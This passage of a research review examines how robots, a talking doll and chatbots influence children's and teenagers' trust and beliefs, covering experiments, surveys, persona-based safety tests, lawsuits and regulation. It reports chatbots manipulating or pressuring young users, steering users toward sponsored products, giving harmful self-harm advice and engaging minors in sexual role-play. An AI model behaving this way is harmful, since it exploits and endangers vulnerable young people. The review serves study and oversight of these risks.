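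This counts against the assumption that children are always more trusting than adults, but the two groups played under different conditions. An experimenter read the results aloud to each child over a video call, with a parent present, while adults played alone and read the results on screen. Some adults may have paid less attention, although the researchers included attention checks. The main analyses were also exploratory, because the team had preregistered different ones.

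Children became suspicious faster when the partner said it had misled them on purpose. Adults recognised the bad intention but followed that partner about as often as the others. Whether the partner was a robot made no overall difference in either age group.

The exception was that older children followed an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that a human apology may seem like good manners, while a robot's may seem sincere because it is unexpected. But each condition had only 28 children, roughly half of them in the older group. The odds ratio of 3.34 has an interval from 1.09 to 10.20, so the difference could be very small or very large.

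Children in the game also found out every time the partner was wrong, which rarely happens with a chatbot. In the adult experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's record affected trust only when people learned the correct answers. A child who asks a chatbot about homework may not find out about a mistake until the teacher marks the work, if at all.

### Why the robot studies seem to disagree

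Some other studies seem to show that young children prefer robots to people, and some seem to show the reverse. Stower, Kappas and Sommer used a selective trust task with 111 children aged 3 to 6 in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024). Each child watched videos of a human and a robot in which either both were accurate or only one was. Children preferred the accurate one when only one was accurate, and leaned towards the robot when both were.

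*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the preference for robots was stronger among younger children, while older ones leaned more towards the human. Children also tended to choose the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to.

This is consistent with Flanagan and colleagues' finding that children trusted humans and robots about equally. Stower and colleagues made children choose between two informants, while Flanagan and colleagues gave each child only one. A child may believe either informant but find the robot more interesting, and this slight preference can decide every choice between them. The preference for robots also appeared when both informants were accurate, whereas the older children's scepticism in the word game was strongest after mistakes.

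*Robots vs. humans (2023)*, a release from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, describes a study by Li and Yow in which children aged 3 to 5 also had just one informant, either a human or a robot. The informant first named familiar objects, such as a ball or a book, correctly or incorrectly. Children accepted new information from an accurate human or robot. Children above the median age of about four and a half tended to reject information from an inaccurate human or robot, but younger children were more willing to believe an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot.

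The type of error may explain part of the difference. Even a 3-year-old can tell that someone who calls a ball a book is wrong. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, the words were new, the partner had already been right several times, and children could recognise each mistake only from the game's feedback. Young children may excuse an obvious error from an adult, a familiar kind of informant, but take the same error from a robot as a sign that it is broken.

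*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that 3-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds chose the accurate robot. The informants gestured instead of speaking, which may have made the robot seem less like someone to learn from. But Stower and colleagues found the strongest preference for robots among their youngest children, so it is unclear which informant 3-year-olds favour. Studies more consistently find that children give considerable weight to accuracy from about age 4 or 5.

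How adults describe a robot may also affect how children judge it. In *The Minds That Matter*, experimenters told children that robots had a "mind", a "heart" or a "body", each standing for a different mental capacity. Children rated all of these robots as better informants and social partners than a control robot. This suggests that product descriptions could affect a child's trust in a system before it has answered anything.

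### Conforming to robots

Conformity experiments come closer to measuring a change in a child's answer, because the child can already see which answer is right. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Three small robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

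The 60 adults did the task alone, with three robots, or with three people secretly working with the researchers. The people made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. Among 43 children aged 7 to 9, those who sat with the robots were less accurate on the 12 misleading rounds than those who did the task alone. They were no less accurate on the other six rounds, so distraction alone does not explain the difference. On the misleading rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer, compared with about half expected from choosing wrong lines at random.

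The title overstates what the experiment can show. Vollmer and colleagues analysed children and adults separately, and detecting an effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Only 20 adults sat with the robots, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on them. No children did the task with human peers, so we don't know whether human peers would have influenced them more or less than the robots did.

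The children may also have given wrong answers aloud without believing them, to avoid disagreeing with the group or with the adult who had introduced the robots as participants. Asch's participants resisted the group more when they wrote their answers privately, and having the children answer privately too would have helped to separate compliance from belief.

*Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) later studied conformity to conversational assistants, but no one seems to have published a version of the children's experiment that uses chatbots. A direct repeat would be somewhat artificial, since a child usually talks to one chatbot in private, not to three that agree. Any influence would probably come less from group pressure than from the child's belief that the chatbot knows the answer.

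### Voice assistants and a talking doll

Research on children's opinions of voice assistants is easier to find than evidence of how the assistants change children's beliefs or behaviour. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which children aged 6 to 11 overestimated how intelligent voice assistants are. This could make children easier to mislead, but it doesn't show that an assistant has changed any other belief.

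*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking doll called Cayla could influence children's judgements. The researchers used a phone to choose which recorded lines the doll played, so it resembled a voice assistant only in that it spoke. The 40 children, aged 4 to 10, first judged whether five acts were acceptable, such as hitting another child or wearing a costume to daycare. Some then played noughts and crosses with the doll or an adult, and judged each act again after hearing their partner call it OK. A control group judged the acts twice without a partner.

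Children with the doll changed more of their answers to "OK" than the control group did. The difference was detectable for moral questions, such as hitting, but not for social conventions, such as the costume. The adult's influence showed the opposite pattern. But only 12 children heard the doll's opinions, and the doll's overall effect barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), so the contrast between moral and conventional questions needs replication. Williams and colleagues also suggest that some children were only testing how Cayla would react.

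The doll did not get children to disobey. Researchers asked 31 of the children to wait five minutes without opening a box that contained a treat. Some waited alone, while others were with the doll or the adult, who urged them to look. Children waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll, 4 minutes 53 seconds alone and 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult. Some children scolded the doll.

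Children's opinions of Cayla, a talking doll, did not correlate with how far they conformed to it. One boy never followed the doll's answers and repeatedly told it that it was wrong, then said in a questionnaire that it always told the truth. A high trust rating is therefore weak evidence that a child will do or believe what a machine says.

### Which source older children would ask

In two studies from the University of Michigan, researchers ask children about chatbots specifically. Both studies are reported in abstracts for a research symposium, which give few details of the methods or results.

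Murugavel and Girouard's *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to compare a chatbot, a grown-up and a doctor in pairs and choose whom they would rather ask about their own health. Children chose the doctor over the chatbot 98% of the time and over the grown-up 96% of the time. They chose the grown-up over the chatbot only 60% of the time, with an interval from about 51% to 69%.

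The children therefore treated the chatbot as a serious alternative to an ordinary adult, but not to a doctor. The abstract doesn't break down the results by age, and 7-year-olds may have answered very differently from 14-year-olds. The choice was also hypothetical, with both sources equally available. In practice, a worried 13-year-old at eleven at night may have a chatbot within reach but no doctor, and might not want to wake a parent.

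This experiment resembles the second step of a selective trust task, in which children choose whom to ask. The children in this experiment received no health information, so it can't show whether they would have believed a chatbot's answer or acted on it.

The second study is closer to a full selective trust task. In *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed 7- to 14-year-olds statements from two chatbots, two doctors or two other adults. Children had to identify which one had made an error, then choose one of the two to answer further questions. Younger children spotted the error less often.

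When the abstract appeared, the team had collected 149 of a planned 288 responses. The abstract doesn't report whether children later avoided the informant that had made the mistake, or whether they were worse at noticing a chatbot's mistakes than a doctor's. It describes the errors as grammatical, and a child who notices bad grammar may still miss a fluent but false medical claim, which is the more likely kind of mistake from a modern chatbot.

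### Chatbots that children built

Ozturk and colleagues studied trust by having 115 learners aged about 7 to 18 build 119 chatbots. The youngest turned toys into talking characters over three weeks of school lessons. The middle group attended a two-day camp, and the oldest took a six-week online course. All of them could set how confident, transparent, formal and assertive their chatbots sounded, on a scale from 1 to 3.

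The two younger groups set their chatbots' confidence at an average of 2.68 and 2.62, compared with 2.29 among 14- to 18-year-olds. The oldest group set transparency higher, at 2.59, compared with 2.18 and 2.28 in the younger groups. Younger children may take a confident tone as a sign of reliability, whereas older ones may prefer a chatbot that admits its limits. However, the three groups were taught differently and the oldest included only 15 people, so Ozturk and colleagues are right to treat the age differences as exploratory.

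The interviews raise a more basic problem with measuring trust. At the camp, for ages 10 to 13, learners designed 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One learner called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. Someone who defines trust this way could give a chatbot the highest score on a trust questionnaire without believing its answers.

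### Friendly and machine-like replies

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested how a chatbot's manner affects adolescents' opinion of it. In the preregistered online experiment, 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 each read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student who was upset that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one conversation, a "relational" chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen, while in the other, a "transparent" chatbot said that AI has no feelings and talked about what usually helps students.

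Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. These percentages leave out 27 adolescents who did not want to talk to either chatbot and four who were unsure. Of all 284 adolescents, about 60% preferred the relational one. Parents read the same conversations and chose a chatbot for their child. They were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one.

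| Adolescents' rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. Given the spread of the ratings and the number of adolescents, the standard error of the helpfulness gap can't be much above 0.13, however the two ratings were correlated, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' test adjusted for background characteristics, which may explain the different result. The data therefore don't show that a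 chatbot can be made less friendly without seeming less helpful.

The experiment also used only one pair of conversations. Besides tone, the conversations differed in the student's lines, and the transparent chatbot gave more general explanation. A different writer might have produced a machine-like chatbot that adolescents liked better.

Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported poorer family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety. These differences were about 4 to 6 points on scales with a standard deviation of 10. Depressive symptoms did not differ detectably between the groups. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so these estimates are rough.

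The pattern fits the idea that warmth appeals most to adolescents who lack it elsewhere, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these adolescents may be at greater risk of emotional reliance. The experiment didn't test this risk, since participants only read someone else's conversation with the chatbot for a few minutes. In the month-long adult trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots became less appealing with use, so a first impression may not predict how attached an adolescent becomes.

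### No comparable trial of changed beliefs

Persuasion experiments with adults measure what participants believe, favour or do before and after a conversation with a language model. No randomised trial seems to have done the same with minors. One may exist in the large medical and educational literature, but if so, researchers do not usually cite it as evidence on AI and persuasion.

The closest health trials randomise parents rather than children. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions (2025)* assigned parents to one of two GPT-4o chatbots, government health material or no message. Parents also used the chatbot in the Chinese trial by Hou and colleagues. Neither trial shows whether a chatbot would persuade a 14-year-old to ask for the vaccine or refuse it. Yang and colleagues plan a trial in Hong Kong that would randomise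 pupils, but it concerns problem gaming and social media use.

The experiments with robots, the doll and written conversations measured children within a single session. The word game by Flanagan and colleagues took about 10 minutes, and the survey by Kim and colleagues about 15. None reports a later measurement, so they provide no evidence about whether an effect would last. The workshops by Ozturk and colleagues lasted longer, but they had no control group and did not test whether a chatbot changed what learners believed about a subject.

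Those workshops came close to a useful experiment. The software secretly rewrote some replies to make them false, so that learners could practise spotting errors. It did this when a learner's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent, so the learners who saw the most errors were probably also the least skilled at the task. If the software had inserted harmless errors at random, a short quiz before the learners heard the corrections could have measured how many of the errors they believed.

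## Surveys, test accounts and case records on young users

Most evidence about young people's everyday use of chatbots comes from researchers who survey teenagers about their experiences or pose as them to see how chatbots reply, and from lawyers and officials who reconstruct cases that ended badly.

### Feeling manipulated or pressured

In 2026, the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin published a nationally representative survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the *Journal of Adolescence*. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% had used a chatbot at least once. About 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured by one, and 47.1% reported at least one of the 13 kinds of harmful experience the researchers asked about.

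The university's release describes the 47.1% as a share of users in one place and of all the teenagers surveyed in another, and HealthDay (2026) repeated the second version. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users. If that is right, about 14% of all the teenagers surveyed felt manipulated or pressured, and about 28% had at least one of the harmful experiences.

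The phrase "manipulated or pressured" in these accounts combines two different experiences, since people often miss manipulation but usually notice pressure. A girl who got messages from a companion app begging her not to log off could say yes, and so could a boy who got repeated chatbot messages suggesting a paid subscription. Some may have been describing fiction, such as threats from a villain in a role-play. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* that 35% of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one.

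### Younger users and careless answers

The 13-year-olds in the American survey reported several kinds of harm more often than older teenagers. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. The last result surprised Hinduja and Patchin, because earlier research had found that LGBTQ+ young people face more risks online.

Boys were also more likely to report every reason for using chatbots, from entertainment to romance. They may use chatbots more intensively, or some may tick "yes" more readily, as a joke or to finish quickly. Such answers inflate estimates of rare harms the most. If 5% of users ticked everything, a true rate of 19% among the rest would appear as 23%, and a true rate of 8% as 13%. Researchers can check for this by excluding people who said yes to nearly every question and seeing whether the differences between groups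 remain.

Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025) also found differences by age in *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a survey of 303 pupils at five Belgian secondary schools about My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Of these pupils, 69.8% said they had ever sent it something. The odds of never having used it rose by about 39% with each extra year of age.

Users then rated how often they felt each of nine emotions after chatting with My AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average was 2.04 for positive emotions and 1.58 for negative ones, so most pupils did not report strong reactions. Younger pupils reported more positive emotions, with a difference of about half a point between ages 13 and 17. Negative emotions did not vary detectably with age, so the younger pupils were not just giving higher ratings to everything.

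Vanhoffelen and colleagues point out that younger adolescents tend to feel more positive in general, so My AI may not explain the difference. They ran the survey in August and September 2023, only a few months after Snapchat made the chatbot free to everyone, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. Enjoying a chatbot is also not evidence that it has changed someone's beliefs.

### Why the surveys give different totals

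A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers found that 64% had used a chatbot, Scientific American reports. Pew also found that about three in ten teenagers used chatbots daily and that 12% used them for emotional support or advice, according to Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). About one in five teenagers got news from chatbots, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026).

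Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, a figure that The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* repeats. This is higher than Pew's figure for chatbots of any kind, although companions are only one kind. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* gives a likely explanation from the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, which is that some teenagers may have counted ordinary chatbots even though the survey defined companions clearly.

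Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) also reports less alarming results from the same survey. It says that 67% found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with people, and that 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Half of teenagers did not trust companions' information or advice, but 23% trusted it "quite a bit" or "completely".

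Estimates of emotional use differ even more. According to The Washington Times (2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The table includes rough conversions for the two surveys that reported shares of users.

| Survey | What young people reported | Share of users | Share of everyone surveyed |
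|---|---|---|---|
| Hinduja and Patchin, ages 13 to 17 | Using a chatbot for emotional or mental health support | 49.2% | About 30% |
| RAND, ages 12 to 21 | Seeking help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Not given | 19.2% |
| The Rithm Project, American teenagers | Using AI for personal and relational support | Not given | 18% |
| Pew, ages 13 to 17 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | Not given | 12% |
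| Ofcom, ages 8 to 17 | Turning to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% | About 7% |

These figures cover different ages, countries and periods, and the wording of the questions probably affects them too. In Ofcom's survey, 9% of children who used chatbots had turned to them for company or someone to talk to. The figure was 48% when the category also included advice.

The same problem makes trends hard to see. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* reported that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 used AI. In November, Ofcom reported that 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Part of the increase may be real, but the two surveys used different questions. The rise in RAND's estimate from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year is better evidence of growth, because its two surveys were similar.

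### Why reported manipulation is not measured influence

Feeling manipulated doesn't mean that someone changed their mind. A teenager who recognises a guilt trip may close the app, while another who has adopted a false belief may remember only a helpful conversation. The percentage who report manipulation depends on three unknown quantities:

reported rate = share manipulated × share of them who notice + share not manipulated × share of them who say yes anyway.

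Suppose a survey asks users whether a chatbot manipulated them. If the chatbot manipulated half of them, 30% of those noticed and said yes, and 10% of the other users said yes by mistake, the reported rate is 20%. The rate is also 20% if the chatbot manipulated a fifth of users, 60% of those noticed and said yes, and 10% of the others again said yes by mistake. The survey can't distinguish these two cases, although the chatbot manipulated two and a half times as many people in the first.

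In the experiments described earlier, most adults did not notice that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books, and adults rated an agreeable chatbot as unbiased. If teenagers respond the same way, surveys will miss much of the influence of agreeable chatbots.

Teenagers may also overestimate what they can detect. Ofcom found that 52% were confident they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those could not identify the AI-generated image they were shown. The test covered only images, and slanted advice from a chatbot may be harder to recognise.

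Researchers could avoid the word "manipulated" and ask about specific events, such as whether a chatbot asked the user to stay after they said goodbye. Ofcom's researchers similarly avoided the term "persuasive design" with participants in *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms*, a study of how the design of online services affects the time children spend on them.

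Surveying parents is a poor substitute for asking young people directly. In Ofcom's November survey, 76% of parents whose children used chatbots were confident that they knew what their child used them for. But Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help* reports that most of the young Americans who sought mental health advice from chatbots told nobody. The surveys covered different countries and ages, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that parents may know little about the most sensitive conversations.

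*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026) analyses what young people typed into AI apps, so it doesn't rely on their memory. The typed text shows which subjects they raised, including any they would not admit to in a survey. But it doesn't show what the chatbot answered or whether the user believed the answer.

### Posing as a minor

Researchers can pretend to be a child to find out what a chatbot would tell one. They invent a persona, decide how it will reveal its age, write its messages and record the chatbot's replies. People or a language model then score each reply against a list of harmful or helpful features.

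*How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant with ten personas, aged 10 or 15, who asked about eating, weight or appearance. Four were curious, four were worried and two showed signs of a possible eating disorder. The researchers checked that the language was simple enough for the personas' ages, and two people with experience of eating disorders helped finalise the scripts. Between December 2023 and January 2024, the team ran each script once on each chatbot, using separate accounts so that one conversation could not affect another.

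Both chatbots discouraged drastic measures and recommended talking to trusted adults or health professionals. But they neither asked for more information before giving advice nor directed the personas to regulated resources such as the National Health Service. They often said that health mattered more than weight, then gave advice that was really about controlling weight. Such advice may be unsuitable for a child with an eating disorder, even if each sentence would seem harmless in a leaflet for the general public.

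Sheen and colleagues looked for themes and did not estimate how often each kind of reply occurs. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and a reply that occurs in 10% of conversations has about a 12% chance of not appearing in any of 20. The models are also nearly three years old, so the study is more useful as an example of a method than as evidence about current products.

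In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with fictional 13-year-olds. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, reports that 44% of replies to a persona struggling with self-harm contained harmful content. The Jed Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, says ChatGPT often ignored warning signs, or gave a warning followed by harmful advice.

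*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes tests with more reassuring results, including some by Common Sense Media, in which most chatbots directed simulated teenagers to crisis services. Chatbots had become much better at responding to direct statements about suicide. These results can be compatible with the 44%, because a reply that contains both a helpline number and harmful information could pass or fail depending on which of the two a test checks for. The tests also used different models and prompts, so the results don't give a single failure rate for chatbots.

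Longer conversations may reveal failures that single questions miss. Children of the Digital Age describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which held 180 conversations of up to ten prompts with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The personas were not children, but single-question tests may miss such failures whatever the persona's age.

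Child-safety benchmarks apply standard prompts and scoring to many models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) has 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *MinorBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. Both concentrate on refusal, so a chatbot could score well and still encourage a lonely 12-year-old to talk to it all night.

### From a test reply to a real child

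Tests can reveal real faults in a chatbot even if, as companies often object, testers behave unlike ordinary users. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products after seeing the results, according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025).

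The objection is stronger when someone treats a test result as the rate of harm in everyday use. Suppose a test finds that 44% of a chatbot's replies to one kind of question are harmful. If one in 500 teenagers' conversations includes such a question, and the chatbot answers it once, about one conversation in 1,100 will contain a harmful reply. If only one in 50,000 includes it, about one in 114,000 will. Researchers need chat logs to estimate how often teenagers ask such questions. Neither the test nor the logs show what a teenager did after reading the reply.

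Personas also tend to state or strongly imply their age, but a real 13-year-old may use an account that says she is 19. Researchers could run the same script several times at each of two stated ages, 13 and 30. Comparing the replies would show whether the chatbot protects users who say they are children. A third set of conversations with no stated age would show how it responds when the user's age is unclear.

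Repeated tests can also show whether products are improving. In June 2026, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced regular research using accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17, to see what social media and video services show children. The notice also covers research on AI chatbots.

### Lawsuits and inquests

Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. A Florida mother alleges that a Character.AI chatbot formed an obsessive relationship with her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, as Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* reports. The families of Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT played a part in the teenagers' deaths. OpenAI denies that it should be held responsible for Adam Raine's death, according to All Global News' *Three in 10 US teens use AI chatbots every day*.

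The document that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and lawyers choose the messages that support them. A judge who lets the case continue decides only that the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, and a settlement usually ends a case without a finding on what caused the harm.

A complete transcript can still show what surveys and test accounts cannot, such as whether a teenager mentioned feeling hopeless in the first week or only after months of daily conversations, and whether the chatbot recommended help, changed the subject or discouraged the user from telling a parent. Message dates can show whether the chatbot's replies changed after the company updated the model. If the company's systems flagged a message, its internal records may also show whether anyone acted on it.

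A transcript can't show whether heavy use was a cause or a symptom of a teenager's distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a large longitudinal study in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. This suggests that distress can come first, but dependence could also make it worse. Messages from friends, medical records and interviews can help establish the order of events, but they don't provide a comparison group.

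Chatbots are now so common that evidence of their use in a case proves little. If 64% of teenagers use them, about 64 of every 100 teenagers who come to serious harm will have used one even if there is no connection. Evidence that a chatbot contributed has to come from the content and timing of its messages and how the teenager responded.

In 2022, a London coroner concluded that online content had contributed in a more than minimal way to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. The inquest concerned social media, but a coroner could examine a chatbot transcript in the same way. An inquest's conclusion is stronger than an allegation because it follows a formal examination of the evidence, though it covers only one death and does not show how many other children are at risk.

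Regulators' investigations need the same care. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd, which runs an AI companion service, had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Opening an investigation does not mean that Ofcom has found a breach. If it does find one, that will show that children could reach the service too easily, but not how the chatbot affected them.

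### What regulators can require companies to reveal

Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (November 2026), came with two surveys, one of 2,081 adults in Great Britain and one of 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Ofcom concludes that people are more likely to engage with chatbots that seem human, and that adults who use chatbots for longer are more likely to see them as human. Each could cause the other, and one round of survey answers can't separate the two effects.

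Company records could help, but Ofcom can't demand them from every chatbot provider. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A companion app that only holds friendly conversations could meet all three conditions.

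The government plans to make chatbot providers deal with illegal harms, to introduce compulsory breaks for children and to ban under-18s from sexualised chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* objects that rules about sexual features could leave out general-purpose assistants, which can also flatter users, imply that they have feelings and prolong conversations. The month-long adult trial gives this objection some support, because its relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment without sexual content.

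Where the Act does apply, Ofcom can examine companies' own risk assessments. It reviewed 104 of these in 2025 and told 11 platforms it had serious concerns. Snapchat's first revised assessment still did not accurately reflect how likely illegal content was on its service, and the company revised it more fully only after Ofcom threatened enforcement. Although the dispute was not about My AI, it is a good reason to check the evidence behind a company's estimate of its own risks before accepting it.

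Some of the largest services will also have to publish annual transparency reports. Ofcom says in *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety* that it will choose its questions according to the type of service, its features and the proportion of its users who are children. For services with chatbots, the most useful information to request would be the results of A/B tests. These could show, for example, whether a version that discourages users from saying goodbye causes teenagers to stay online past midnight.

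The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand unpublished information of this kind without first accusing a company of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor their effects on children and teenagers. The answers could reveal what a company measured and when it learned of a problem. But an order for existing records can't produce data on dependence if the company never measured it.

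The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states in 2026, of which 16 became law. California had already passed its companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

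From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress, because more people use the product or because the software detects distress better. To tell these causes apart, California would also need the number of users and an independent check of how many conversations involving distress the software misses.
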